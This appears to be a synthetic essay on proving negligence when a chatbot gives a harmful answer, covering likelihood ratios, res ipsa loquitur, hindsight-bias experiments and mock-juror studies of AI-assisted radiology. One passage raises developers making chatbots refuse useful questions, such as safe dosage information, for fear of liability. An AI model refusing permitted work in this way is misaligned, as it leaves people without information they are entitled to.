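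Hedden and *Hindsight Evidence* also disagree about whether to ask jurors to imagine how events could have gone otherwise. Hedden fears that this could lead them to abandon a sound inference. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that it helps them draw one, because people readily see that carelessness would explain an injury but forget to ask how often careful people cause the same injury. The essay cites an experiment by Ruth Beyth-Marom and Baruch Fischhoff in which people failed to look for the equivalent rate but used it when given it. The essay has the better argument for AI cases, since a transcript doesn't show how often a careful developer's chatbot would produce the same answer.

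### Three kinds of evidence from a billion conversations

Suppose that a chatbot developed with reasonable care gives a dangerous answer to one query in a hundred million, and a careless developer's chatbot to one in a million. Each chatbot answers a billion queries a year, one per conversation, and the failures are independent. The strength of the evidence about a developer's care depends on what someone has learned.

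| What somebody learns | Careful developer | Careless developer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one output this year was harmful | 99.995% likely | Practically certain | About 1 |
| A conversation picked in advance was harmful | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| How many outputs were harmful | About 10 expected | About 1,000 expected | Nearly decisive |

The existence of a harmful output is almost no evidence of carelessness, because both developers were nearly certain to produce one. But if an auditor picks a single conversation before anyone knows how it went, and it turns out to be harmful, the odds of carelessness rise a hundredfold. A yearly total below about 215 harmful outputs would be evidence of care, and a higher total would be evidence of carelessness. Neither developer would realistically come near that figure, so the yearly count would settle the matter.

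The number of dangerous answers is weaker evidence of carelessness if they share a cause. A careful developer might have a 1% chance of missing a flaw that produces a thousand of them. A count of about a thousand would then be roughly 100 times as likely from the careless developer as from the careful one. That is strong evidence of carelessness, but the developer could still have been careful and unlucky.

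Like the auditor's discovery, the injured man's transcript records one harmful conversation, but nobody picked that conversation in advance. It reached the jury because it was harmful, a distortion called a selection effect. If the chatbot had injured someone else instead, the jurors would be reading that person's transcript.

The jurors have learned that at least one injured user sued the company. The weight of that fact depends on how often injured users sue. The table below assumes that each harmful output has the same independent chance of leading to a suit. A ratio below 1 favours the company.

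| Share of harmful outputs that lead to a suit | Ratio if the company faces at least one suit | Ratio if it faces exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 10.5 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64 | 37 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5 | 99 |

If every injured user sues, both the careful and the careless developer end up in court, so being sued is not in itself evidence of carelessness. But a developer that faces only one suit is almost certainly careful, because a careless one would face about a thousand. If injured users very rarely sue, a careful developer will probably never face a suit, so a suit is nearly as strong evidence of carelessness as the auditor's discovery. Jurors who ignore the injury are in effect assuming that most victims sue, and jurors who multiply the odds of carelessness by 100 are assuming that hardly any do.

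If one developer in 20 is careless, a ratio of 10.5 means a 36% chance that the company was careless, and a ratio of 64 means a 77% chance. The verdict could therefore depend on a figure that neither side is likely to know. Many people who follow bad advice never discover that it was bad, so suits may well be rare, which helps the plaintiff. Publicity can quickly make suits more common if it leads other victims to recognize what happened to them.

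A judge who handles such suits from the whole industry has different information. Suppose there are as many careful developers as careless ones, all of the same size, and every harmful output leads to a suit. The careless developers will face 1,000 suits for every 10 against the careful ones, so 99% of the judge's cases will be against careless developers. A case drawn at random has a ratio of 100, while the fact that a developer has been sued at least once has a ratio of 1. Both figures are correct, because careless developers are sued far more often but are no more likely to be sued at least once. Once the judge knows how many suits each developer has faced, that number replaces both ratios.

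All these ratios assume that care reduces the failure rate a hundredfold. If the best known precautions only halve the rate, even the auditor's discovery has a ratio of only 2. Jurors who see an appalling answer may easily overestimate how much anyone could have done to prevent it.

### Accidents that speak for themselves

Courts have long allowed some accidents to serve as evidence of negligence on their own. In the English case of *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not show what anyone inside had done wrong, but the court let him recover damages. The rule is called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The *Restatement (Third)* applies it when an accident is of a type that "ordinarily happens as a result of the negligence" of people in the defendant's position. American courts have applied it to sponges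 left inside patients, cars that run off empty roads and livestock loose on a public street.

*Hindsight Evidence* treats the rule as an extreme case of ordinary reasoning from outcomes, in which the likelihood ratio is high enough to get the plaintiff's case to a jury. A careful warehouse rarely drops a barrel on anyone, but one that handled a billion barrels a year might drop ten on people despite excellent care.

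Whether a dangerous chatbot answer "ordinarily" comes from negligence also depends on how common negligence is. At the rates above, careless developers produce about 84% of dangerous answers if one developer in 20 is careless, but only about 9% if one in 1,000 is. In the second case, the inference from a dangerous answer to negligence fails, even though each careless developer's chatbot is a hundred times as dangerous as a careful developer's.

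In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) proposes a version of the rule for AI. He is a Yale law professor who prefers negligence to strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. He is concerned about cases like a chatbot encouraging a teenager to commit suicide, or agreeing with a psychotic man's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him. He expects these plaintiffs could usually find proof of negligence, but at a cost that deters some from suing and leads others to settle for less. Expert witnesses are also scarce, because many people with the right knowledge used to work for AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

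Under his "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of breach. The jury could find for the plaintiff but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

Ramakrishnan leaves open several definitions of a malfunction, and the choice affects how often developers could face an inference of negligence. One definition covers conduct that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. The answer about the painkiller would probably fall outside this definition, since a pharmacist who made the same mistake would be careless but not a criminal. Another covers behaviour that violates clear expectations of safety, which would probably include the answer. A third covers behaviour that contradicts the developer's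 specific intentions. That would include almost any serious error, so developers would face a possible inference of negligence in nearly every case.

Ramakrishnan calls an egregious malfunction "a powerful (if not conclusive) indication of negligence". He thinks it suggests that the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk of such behaviour or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. His argument is convincing when a chatbot encourages a delusion over weeks of conversation, because a long run of bad replies is hard to blame on one unlucky draw. It is much weaker for a single wrong answer of a kind too rare for ordinary testing to reveal.

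A Georgia court refused to infer negligence from the mere fact that a model makes mistakes. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, arguing that it was negligent to release a product it knew would invent facts. The court ruled in May 2025 that such a rule "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Careful and careless developers are about equally likely to release a model that makes some error (a likelihood ratio of about 1), which supports the court on this point.

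The ruling does not show how a better-prepared plaintiff would fare. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done or how OpenAI fell short of that, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes two other grounds on which the court rejected the claim, including that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. Goldman adds that a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts judge it.

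Ramakrishnan also answers an argument that making negligence easier to prove would leave the public with less information. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira have argued that negligence suits expose company misconduct because plaintiffs have to investigate it. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make an injured person with a strong case pay extra to benefit everyone else. He also expects plaintiffs to keep investigating, since juries tend to award more when they see worse conduct, and several early suits against OpenAI already contain detailed allegations about rushed safety testing.

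Other scholars would rely less on negligence. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that technologies such as AI will inevitably injure a few people and that those who use such technologies should pay regardless of fault. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey would apply different kinds of liability to different AI harms, and none to some. In an abstract reprinted by LexBlog, they criticize "modest, piecemeal approaches." Under strict liability, a court would not need to ask what one output proves about care. Ramakrishnan objects that developers would respond by making chatbots refuse useful questions. For example, if a company had to pay whenever someone used dosage information to harm themselves, its chatbot might stop telling anyone what a safe dose is.

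In negligence, a single harmful output is the strongest evidence when careful developers would probably not produce even one like it in a year. If a cheap, well-known filter cuts the rate to one in a trillion, a careful developer with a billion queries has about a 0.1% chance of any such failure. One failure then has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 against a developer whose rate is one in a million, even if every victim sues. At the original rates, one harmful output among a million queries has a ratio of about 64, so the same mistake is much stronger evidence against a small start-up than against a company with a billion queries.

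Even where a single output is weak evidence, a rule that lets the case go forward may lead to better evidence. *Hindsight Evidence* notes that *res ipsa loquitur* arose when plaintiffs had no way to obtain a defendant's records, and that it pressed defendants to explain themselves. Plaintiffs can now demand documents before trial, but those documents will not show how often a model gives dangerous answers if nobody has counted them. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating harms at all. His stronger rule would partly offset this by requiring developers to prove their care. A developer would then want to be able to tell the jury that it had checked and found about ten dangerous answers in a billion.

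## Experiments on chance, cause and surprise in hindsight judgments

What jurors believe caused a chatbot's dangerous answer may affect how predictable the answer looks in hindsight. It may seem inevitable if someone gives them a cause, but unpredictable if they see it as bad luck. Psychologists have tested both possibilities using battles, tennis matches and car crashes, but not chatbots.

### An unexpected downpour

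Wasserman, Lempert and Hastie (1991) repeated Fischhoff's experiment on the war between the British and the Gurkhas, adding two versions that explained the outcome. One attributed a British victory to the troops' tight discipline. The other attributed the result to chance, saying that "a sudden downpour, totally unexpected in the middle of the dry season" had changed the fight.

People who read about the troops' discipline showed as much hindsight bias as people who read only the ending, while those who read about the downpour showed none. This is probably because rain could have helped either side, so it gave readers no reason to think the winner had been likely to win all along.

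This result counts against the idea that randomness makes AI failures look more foreseeable, but it may not apply to chatbots. No officer chose the rain, whereas a company that runs a chatbot chooses to let it draw its words at random and sets the temperature. A closer comparison would be a general who rolls dice to decide whether to attack. His soldiers may accept that the roll was unlucky and still think he should have expected to lose sometimes.

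The readers also had no reason to doubt the downpour, because the experimenters presented it as a fact, whereas jurors would hear about bad luck from the company's own expert. Jurors may also dislike the explanation. Roese and Vohs describe evidence that people find it threatening to think that chance decides many outcomes, and that people with a stronger need for control or certainty show more hindsight bias. They also cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people can picture many causes and outcomes when they look ahead, but fix on a single outcome when they look back and so neglect the role of chance.

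Even jurors who accept that a failure was bad luck could misjudge the company. Wasserman and colleagues asked people how likely each side was to win one battle, but the Hand formula requires a failure rate, which jurors could still overestimate. These jurors could also show outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey found even among people who knew the odds.

### How a cause makes an outcome look inevitable

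The psychologist Steffen Nestler and colleagues developed Wasserman's finding into the causal model theory of hindsight bias. According to this theory, someone who learns of an outcome tries to explain it. They search the story and their general knowledge for earlier facts that might have caused the outcome, and judge how well each fact explains it. The outcome seems inevitable if one of these facts explains it easily, and there is little or no hindsight bias if none does.

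The theory can also explain why the people who read only the ending showed the full bias. Fischhoff's passage is full of details about troops, weather and terrain, so readers could find a cause for either side's victory on their own.

Yopchick and Kim (2012) tried to remove these ready-made causes by cutting each story to a few sentences. They gave 150 students four stories, one of them about a battle between Hutus and Tutsis. Some students read only that the battle took place. Others also read that the Hutus had shown superior discipline in 90% of earlier battles, and others that the Hutus had begun the day by travelling west in 90% of them. Half the students in each group also learned that the Hutus had won, and had to answer as if they didn't know. In a second experiment, with 100 new students, the Hutus lost, so their discipline now suggested the wrong outcome. The table gives the average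 probability students assigned to the actual outcome, across all four stories.

| Outcome, and what else students read | Without knowing the outcome | Knowing the outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutus win, nothing else | 53.2% | 53.7% | +0.5 |
| Hutus win, they travelled west | 48.4% | 55.2% | +6.8 |
| Hutus win, they were disciplined | 60.3% | 68.8% | +8.5 |
| Hutus lose, nothing else | 52.2% | 59.8% | +7.6 |
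| Hutus lose, they were disciplined | 56.0% | 39.3% | −16.7 |

In the first experiment, only the rise of 8.5 points was statistically significant. Yopchick and Kim concluded that people need a cause as well as the outcome to show hindsight bias. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Travelling west is a poor explanation for winning a battle, yet the students who read about it shifted almost as much as those who read about discipline. The two shifts differ by 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The 8-point gap between the students who read about discipline and those who read nothing else is also within the margin of error.

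The last row seems to show reversed hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome rate it as less likely than people who don't. But the reversal depends on an odd estimate from the comparison group. Those students read that the Hutus were disciplined, did not know who won, and rated a Hutu defeat 56.0% likely. Students with the same information in the first experiment rated a Hutu victory 60.3% likely, which leaves 39.7% for a defeat. The reversal disappears if that figure is used instead. The wording of the question changed slightly between the experiments, which may have contributed to the difference.

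Roese and Vohs cite several other experiments that support causal model theory, in which events with a straightforward explanation produced more hindsight bias than ambiguous ones. But the short-story experiments don't show how much bias remains when people know an outcome and know of no cause for it, as when a juror reads an inexplicable answer.

A cause may also make a failure seem inevitable without making it seem foreseeable. Roese and Vohs distinguish the belief that an event had to happen from the belief that one could have seen it coming. They expect causal explanations to strengthen mainly the first belief, though they call the evidence for such distinctions sparse. *On Being Wise After the Event* (Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007) cites research on Leipzig's bid to host the Olympics, in which people looking back saw the result as both inevitable and unforeseeable. A juror might similarly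 believe that a chatbot was bound to fail because its weights contained the fault from release, but that nobody could have found the fault in time. Breach depends on what the company could have foreseen, so this juror could find for the company without contradiction.

### What surprise does

Psychologists disagree about whether a surprising outcome increases or reduces hindsight bias. Ofir and Mazursky (1997), in *Does a Surprising Outcome Reinforce or Reverse the Hindsight Bias?*, treat surprise as a cue from which people infer that the outcome is far from anything they would have predicted. In their three experiments, mildly or moderately surprising outcomes produced the ordinary bias. They argue that a very surprising outcome removes or reverses it.

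Pezzo (2003), in *Surprise, Defense, or Making Sense*, argues that surprise makes people search for an explanation. If they find one, the surprise fades and they show more hindsight bias than usual. If they don't, the surprise remains, and the bias shrinks or reverses. Expected outcomes produce little bias because there is little to explain. Pezzo reports four experiments that support this model.

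The two accounts make the same prediction about an outcome that stays baffling, but different predictions about one that is surprising at first and makes sense later. In *Can Exposure to Post-outcome Information "Debias" the Hindsight Bias?*, Ash (2006) designed a test that could distinguish them. He had 133 students read an evenly balanced story about a tennis match or an ancient battle and mark on a scale which side they expected to win. After learning the result, some read nothing more, while others read a discussion that repeated only the facts favouring the winner or only those favouring the loser. A week later, they all tried to remember where they had put their marks.

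On a scale from −38.5 to 38.5, the average student had leaned very slightly towards the eventual loser (−0.86) but remembered leaning towards the winner (5.33). The students who had read the arguments for the loser found the result most surprising and showed the largest hindsight bias, which fits Pezzo's model. If surprise worked as a simple cue, these students should have shown the least bias. They should also have shown the least bias if the outcome blended automatically into what people already know, as in Fischhoff's original account, because the arguments for the loser should have counteracted it.

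The result suggests that a company's lawyer could do harm by spending a day on all the reasons to expect a safe answer. But Ash's students were trying to remember their own predictions, and jurors never made any. Other experiments also found that thinking about alternatives helps. Roese and Vohs describe one in which physicians learned the correct diagnosis and then gave a reason each competing diagnosis might have been right. This reduced their hindsight bias but didn't remove it.

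The number of alternatives people consider seems to affect hindsight bias. In experiments by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, people who had to think of ten ways things could have turned out differently showed more bias than people who had to think of two. Ten are hard to think of, and people apparently take the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was likely. *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment* also describes how the bias can reverse when the actual outcome is hard to bring to mind. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend considering only two or three alternatives.

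Chatbots offer a way around this difficulty because nobody has to imagine the alternatives. An engineer can ask the chatbot the injured man's question a thousand times and give the jurors the other answers, so they can see whether nearly all of them warn about bleeding. The experiments on invented reasons don't show whether this would reduce hindsight bias, but jurors would at least learn how often the chatbot gets this question wrong.

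Müller and Stahlberg (2007), in *The Role of Surprise in Hindsight Bias*, combine the rival accounts. In their model, people can take surprise directly as a sign that their prediction was far from the outcome. Surprise can also prompt a deliberate search for an explanation, which it then biases because surprised people more readily recall facts that fit their surprise. Blank, Musch and Pohl report that three experiments supported the model. If the model is right, surprise pushes hindsight judgments in opposite directions at once, and the net effect will vary from case to case.

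Hindsight bias also depends on who is looking back. According to Roese and Vohs, people who feel they controlled a situation tend to say after a failure that they could never have seen it coming, which protects them from blame. Bystanders, such as voters after an election, more often say they knew it would happen. Jurors are bystanders, but the engineers who testify for the company are not, so the engineers may honestly understate how predictable the failure was while the jurors overstate it.

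### Bad luck, mystery or a known cause

In the blood-thinner case, jurors could hear three descriptions of the same answer. The company's expert might call it an unlucky draw that occurs once in every 100,000 times the question is asked. An engineer might admit that nobody knows why the model wrote it. The man's expert might offer a cause, such as online posts in the training data that called the combination harmless. These psychologists were not writing about AI, but their accounts imply different reactions to each description.

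| Account of hindsight bias | Unlucky random draw | Nobody knows why | Cause supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischhoff: the outcome blends into what people know | Usual bias | Usual bias | More bias |
| Causal model theory | Little or none | Little, unless jurors find a cause themselves | More bias |
| Pezzo: surprise starts a search for an explanation | Little, if luck gives no reason to expect the answer | Reduced or reversed if the answer is surprising | Most bias if the answer was surprising at first |
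| Ofir and Mazursky: surprise is a cue | Reduced or reversed if the answer is very surprising | Reduced or reversed if the answer is very surprising | More bias if the cause makes the answer less surprising |

The accounts disagree about how chance and unexplained outcomes affect hindsight bias, but all of them imply that a convincing cause increases it. Opacity by itself should therefore protect a developer more often than it harms one, but that protection is at risk when someone offers a story about why the system failed.

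A trial will usually provide a cause, because to prove breach the man has to name something the company should have done, such as checking answers about drugs. The missing check then becomes the reason he was hurt, even if the answer itself was a random draw. Roese and Vohs report that imagining a different outcome tends to reduce hindsight bias when people picture only the outcome, but tends to increase it when they focus on an action that would have changed the result, such as an athlete training harder. People focus on an action in this way when they think the man would have been fine if the company had checked the answer. So the conditions that removed the bias in the downpour experiment may rarely exist in court.

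Jurors may also supply a cause themselves. A juror who believes that AI companies rush their products to market, or that chatbots repeat whatever is on the internet, already has an explanation for almost any bad answer. That explanation would fit equally well whether or not the company had been careful.

The predicted bias could also depend on what the chatbot said. Most people now know that chatbots make mistakes, so a wrong answer about painkillers may not surprise them much. In that case, Pezzo's model implies little hindsight bias, while Ofir and Mazursky's account implies the usual amount. If the chatbot had told the man to rub bleach on his back, jurors would probably be far more surprised, and both accounts imply that the bias would shrink or reverse unless somebody explained the answer.

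A reversed bias would also be an error. Even if ordinary testing would have produced the bleach answer dozens of times before release, jurors who find the answer baffling may decide that nobody could have foreseen it and excuse a company that never ran the tests.

No experiment on AI errors appears to have compared these descriptions, or even to have told some people that an error was random and others that it was not. The predictions in the table are therefore extrapolated from research on other topics. The prediction about random draws is the least certain, because the downpour was an accident of nature, whereas a chatbot's randomness is part of its design.

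### Animations, diagrams and transcripts

The way lawyers present an event can change hindsight judgments even when the facts stay the same. *The Propensity Effect* (Roese, Fessel and colleagues, 2006) compared computer animations of traffic accidents, which lawyers increasingly show in court, with written descriptions and diagrams. According to the summary in *The Visualization Trap* (Roese and Vohs, 2010), some people saw or read about normal traffic, others learned of a driver's mistake but not the crash that followed, and others learned of both. Hindsight bias was more than twice as large with the animation as with the text and diagrams.

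The animation also produced an effect in the opposite direction. People who watched the driver's mistake but not the crash were more likely to say they could see a serious accident coming than people who watched the crash were to say they had seen it coming. Roese and colleagues called this the propensity effect. It appeared only when people judged close to the moment of impact. Roese and Vohs compare it to watching a baseball come off the bat and feeling sure it will leave the park. The effect did not appear when people paged through still photographs of the same traffic at their own speed, which suggests it depends on seeing movement.

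The doubling found in one set of experiments needs confirmation, especially since other claims about the power of images have come into doubt. Roese and Vohs mention a finding that brain scans made research results more persuasive, but they also cite later work that found no such effect. In *The hindsight bias in temporal predictions of animated automobile accidents*, Calvillo and Gomes (2010) showed people eight animations and had those who didn't know the endings stop each one when they felt certain of an accident. In a 2011 follow-up, they reported that surprise affects the difference between people who know the ending and people who don't. These studies extend the research on animation but do not repeat the comparison with diagrams.

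A transcript of a chatbot conversation is more like the text and diagrams than the animations. It contains no moving objects, and jurors can read it at their own speed, as people did with the photographs. It also records what happened, whereas an accident animation reconstructs it. Fessel and Roese (2011), in *Hindsight bias, visual aids, and legal decision making*, warn that reconstructions look clear while hiding gaps in the data. The words in a transcript need no guesswork, but jurors don't see the millions of other conversations. So there is little reason to expect a transcript to double the bias as the animations did, though people who read the text and diagrams still showed some.

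Like an animation, a transcript presents events in order and leads to an ending that jurors already know. Miceli and colleagues (2010) found that hindsight bias was strongest when people who knew an outcome read the events in chronological order, and weaker when they read them in random order. Chronological order makes it easier to see one event as the cause of the next. Courts could hardly present a conversation out of order, so this part of the effect may be unavoidable.

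The order probably matters most in long conversations. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people watched or read about an unfolding event and repeatedly estimated how likely a particular ending was. Once they knew the ending, they tried to recreate their estimates. They remembered the pattern well, including how quickly their confidence had grown, but placed each increase too early. The sequence lasted less than a minute. If the same thing happens with conversations that last for weeks, jurors who know that a user came to harm will think the danger was plain earlier than it was. If a careful reviewer without that knowledge would have become alarmed at the three-hundredth message, jurors might honestly believe the alarm should have come at the two-hundredth, and blame the company for every message in between.

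The blood-thinner case leaves little room for this error, because the transcript is one question and one answer, with no build-up for jurors to misplace. A plaintiff's lawyer might still play the exchange as a screen recording, with the dangerous sentence appearing word by word. That would add movement, but not the movement towards a collision that made people feel a crash coming.

### Obvious once somebody points it out

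Radiologists have long experience of how hindsight changes what people see. When a patient develops cancer, a specialist can look back at an old X-ray and point to a faint shadow that the first radiologist missed. In *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, Brady (2016) quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once jurors can see the abnormality themselves, it is hard to convince them to excuse a trained specialist who missed it, especially if the delay deprived the patient of a chance of a cure.

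The change can be large. Brady lists a 1993 study in which Harvey and colleagues examined earlier mammograms of patients later found to have breast cancer. Reviewers who didn't know about the later findings identified signs of cancer in 41% of the earlier images, while those who did know found signs in 75%. Some of the additional signs may have been real, since a faint mark is easier to recognize if you know where to look. But the original radiologist didn't know where to look, so the 41% is the better guide to what a careful reader would have noticed.

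The same happens with non-medical pictures. Blank, Musch and Pohl describe experiments in which a blurred image slowly became clear. People who already knew what it showed thought that they, or others, could have recognized it much earlier than was possible.

A Wisconsin appeals court took account of this problem in a ruling that Brady quotes, holding that a radiologist can take reasonable care and still miss an abnormality that would, on average, have been found. Brady also warns that plaintiffs' lawyers like to turn a duty to read X-rays correctly into a duty to read this particular X-ray correctly, as though any miss proved carelessness. The injured man's lawyer could likewise turn a duty to take care over a billion answers into a duty to get this one right.

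The comparison is limited because the first radiologist looked at the image, while nobody at the chatbot company saw the answer about the painkiller before the man did. The radiology cases are a better match for evidence the company did have, such as a log of test answers or a file of complaints. Suppose the company's testers read 50,000 answers before release, including one mildly misleading reply about blood thinners. In court, jurors would see that reply by itself and wonder how anyone could have overlooked it. A fairer test would copy the blind reading of the mammograms. Independent reviewers would get the whole log without knowing about the injury, and the court would learn how many flagged that reply.

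## Experiments in which mock jurors judge harm involving AI

Researchers have begun asking members of the public to decide imaginary lawsuits about AI errors. The experiment most relevant to chatbot cases, again about radiology, tested whether mock jurors change their verdicts when they learn how often an AI is wrong.

### A missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 US adults. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and 682 read about one who missed cancer in a patient's chest. In both stories the radiologist was sued, and each mock juror decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

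The researchers randomly varied what people read about AI. Some read nothing about it, while others read that an AI had also missed the abnormality or that an AI had found it. Two further versions added an error rate. The false omission rate, set at 1%, is the share of scans the AI calls clear that contain an abnormality. The false discovery rate, set at 50%, is the share of scans the AI flags that are actually clear. The table shows how many people sided with the plaintiff, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

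| What the mock jurors learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, false omission rate 1% | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, false discovery rate 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, support for the plaintiff was 16.6 percentage points higher when the AI had correctly flagged the bleed than when there was no AI. Part of this increase is fair, because a radiologist who overrules a warning has more to explain than one who never got one. But the mock jurors also knew that this warning was right, and one correct flag doesn't show how many flags are false alarms. When they learned that half were, support for the plaintiff fell by 24.1 points, to a level not significantly different from that without AI.

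In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI "is magic" and makes no mistakes until someone tells them otherwise. If so, the mock jurors first assumed that a flag almost always meant a bleed, then corrected that assumption when they were told the rate.

Still, the experiment doesn't show that the correction led to better verdicts. A false discovery rate of 50% means that a flagged patient has a 50% chance of having a brain bleed. Asking a colleague for a second opinion is a small burden compared with half the harm of severe brain damage, so a juror who applied the Hand formula could have treated the figure as evidence that the radiologist was negligent.

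The false omission rate is also easy to misunderstand. Suppose the AI reads 1,000 scans and flags 100 of them. At the disclosed rates, 50 of the flagged scans and 9 of the 900 unflagged scans contain a bleed. The AI has therefore missed 9 of 59 bleeds, or about 15%, although a juror who hears "1%" may think it misses one bleed in a hundred.

This rate may have helped the radiologist because mock jurors reasoned that a bleed must have been hard to see if such a reliable AI missed it. Bernstein and colleagues suggest instead that thinking about random imperfection in the AI made people more forgiving of the human. Testing a higher false omission rate of 10% could help separate the two explanations. The higher rate should help the radiologist less if jurors were judging how hard the bleed was to see, but at least as much if a reminder that everything makes mistakes is enough.

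The cancer results are weaker. Disclosing the rates lowered support for the plaintiff by 7.1 points when the AI had missed the cancer and by 5.6 points when the AI had found it. If the five groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 136 people, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes as different in severity.

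The same team then varied how the radiologist worked, and *Nature Health* published the results in March 2026. In the case described in the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an AI correctly flagged the brain scan of a 50-year-old emergency patient, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots, and suffered irreversible brain damage. The share of mock jurors who sided with the patient was 74.7% (106 of 142) when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, and 52.9% (74 of 140) when the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it.

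The extra reading did not change the diagnosis or the injury. Mock jurors may have rewarded the effort, or they may have decided that a bleed someone missed twice must have been faint. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the researchers did not examine why. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would help when the AI also misses the bleed.

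According to Baird, radiologists who fear the penalty for disagreeing with AI have a reason to go along with its doubtful flags, and patients then go through unnecessary tests.

### When doctors follow or reject an AI's advice

An earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), also found that mock jurors judge doctors harshly for overruling an AI. About 2,000 US adults, a representative sample recruited in March 2020, each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital used an AI to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in all four versions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

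Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
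| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In the original 2020 experiment, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had advised against it, although the treatment and the harm were the same. A replication confirmed that people prefer doctors who accept standard advice, but the effect was much smaller. Among Americans, the gap between accepting and rejecting the standard dose shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. Verdict predictions based on the original figures are therefore likely to overstate how much an AI's agreement protects a doctor.

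Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople, but they too rated a doctor who rejected standard advice lower (5.31) than one who accepted it (6.03).

Some of this preference could be hindsight bias. People who learn that a doctor overruled an AI and the patient suffered may conclude that the AI was right and that the doctor should have known. But they may also believe that doctors should listen to a tool their hospital has approved. Separating these explanations would require some participants to read about a patient who recovered. Tacconelli and colleagues kept the harm in every version because a malpractice suit requires an injury.

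### Blaming the company, the user or the machine

All of these mock jurors judged a doctor who used AI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the blood-thinner case by including the company that deployed the system. Its 199 American participants each judged two of four accidents: a voice-cloning scam, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI itself.

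About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Three earlier studies in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) suggest that this depends mostly on whether a person thinks it makes sense to blame a machine at all. An AI cannot legally be at fault, so Nguyen and colleagues next told participants this and asked them to divide the fault again.

When participants removed the AI, they often did not give all of its share of the blame to the company. One participant had assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After removing the AI, this person lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user. Many of these judgments scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but in 26 the victim or user gained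 more than a proportional increase would have given them.

Jurors may be less hard on AI companies than some worry, because a juror who thinks "the AI did it" may blame the company less, even if the failure looks obvious in hindsight. But in each of these stories, the victim or the user had done something jurors could blame them for, such as ignoring two emails that recommended backups. The man who asked about a painkiller did nothing comparable, so jurors would have fewer ways to shift blame away from the company.

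Nguyen and colleagues also taught some participants legal rules under which a small change in fault has a large effect on compensation. One participant had assigned 20% of the fault to the author of the leaked manuscript. After learning that any fault would cost the author all compensation, this person reduced the share to zero and explained that the author could not have foreseen what the editor would do. Kamin and Rachlinski suspected that some of their students had also reasoned backwards from a verdict. Such changes were rare in Nguyen and colleagues' study, where only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold that mattered under the rule.

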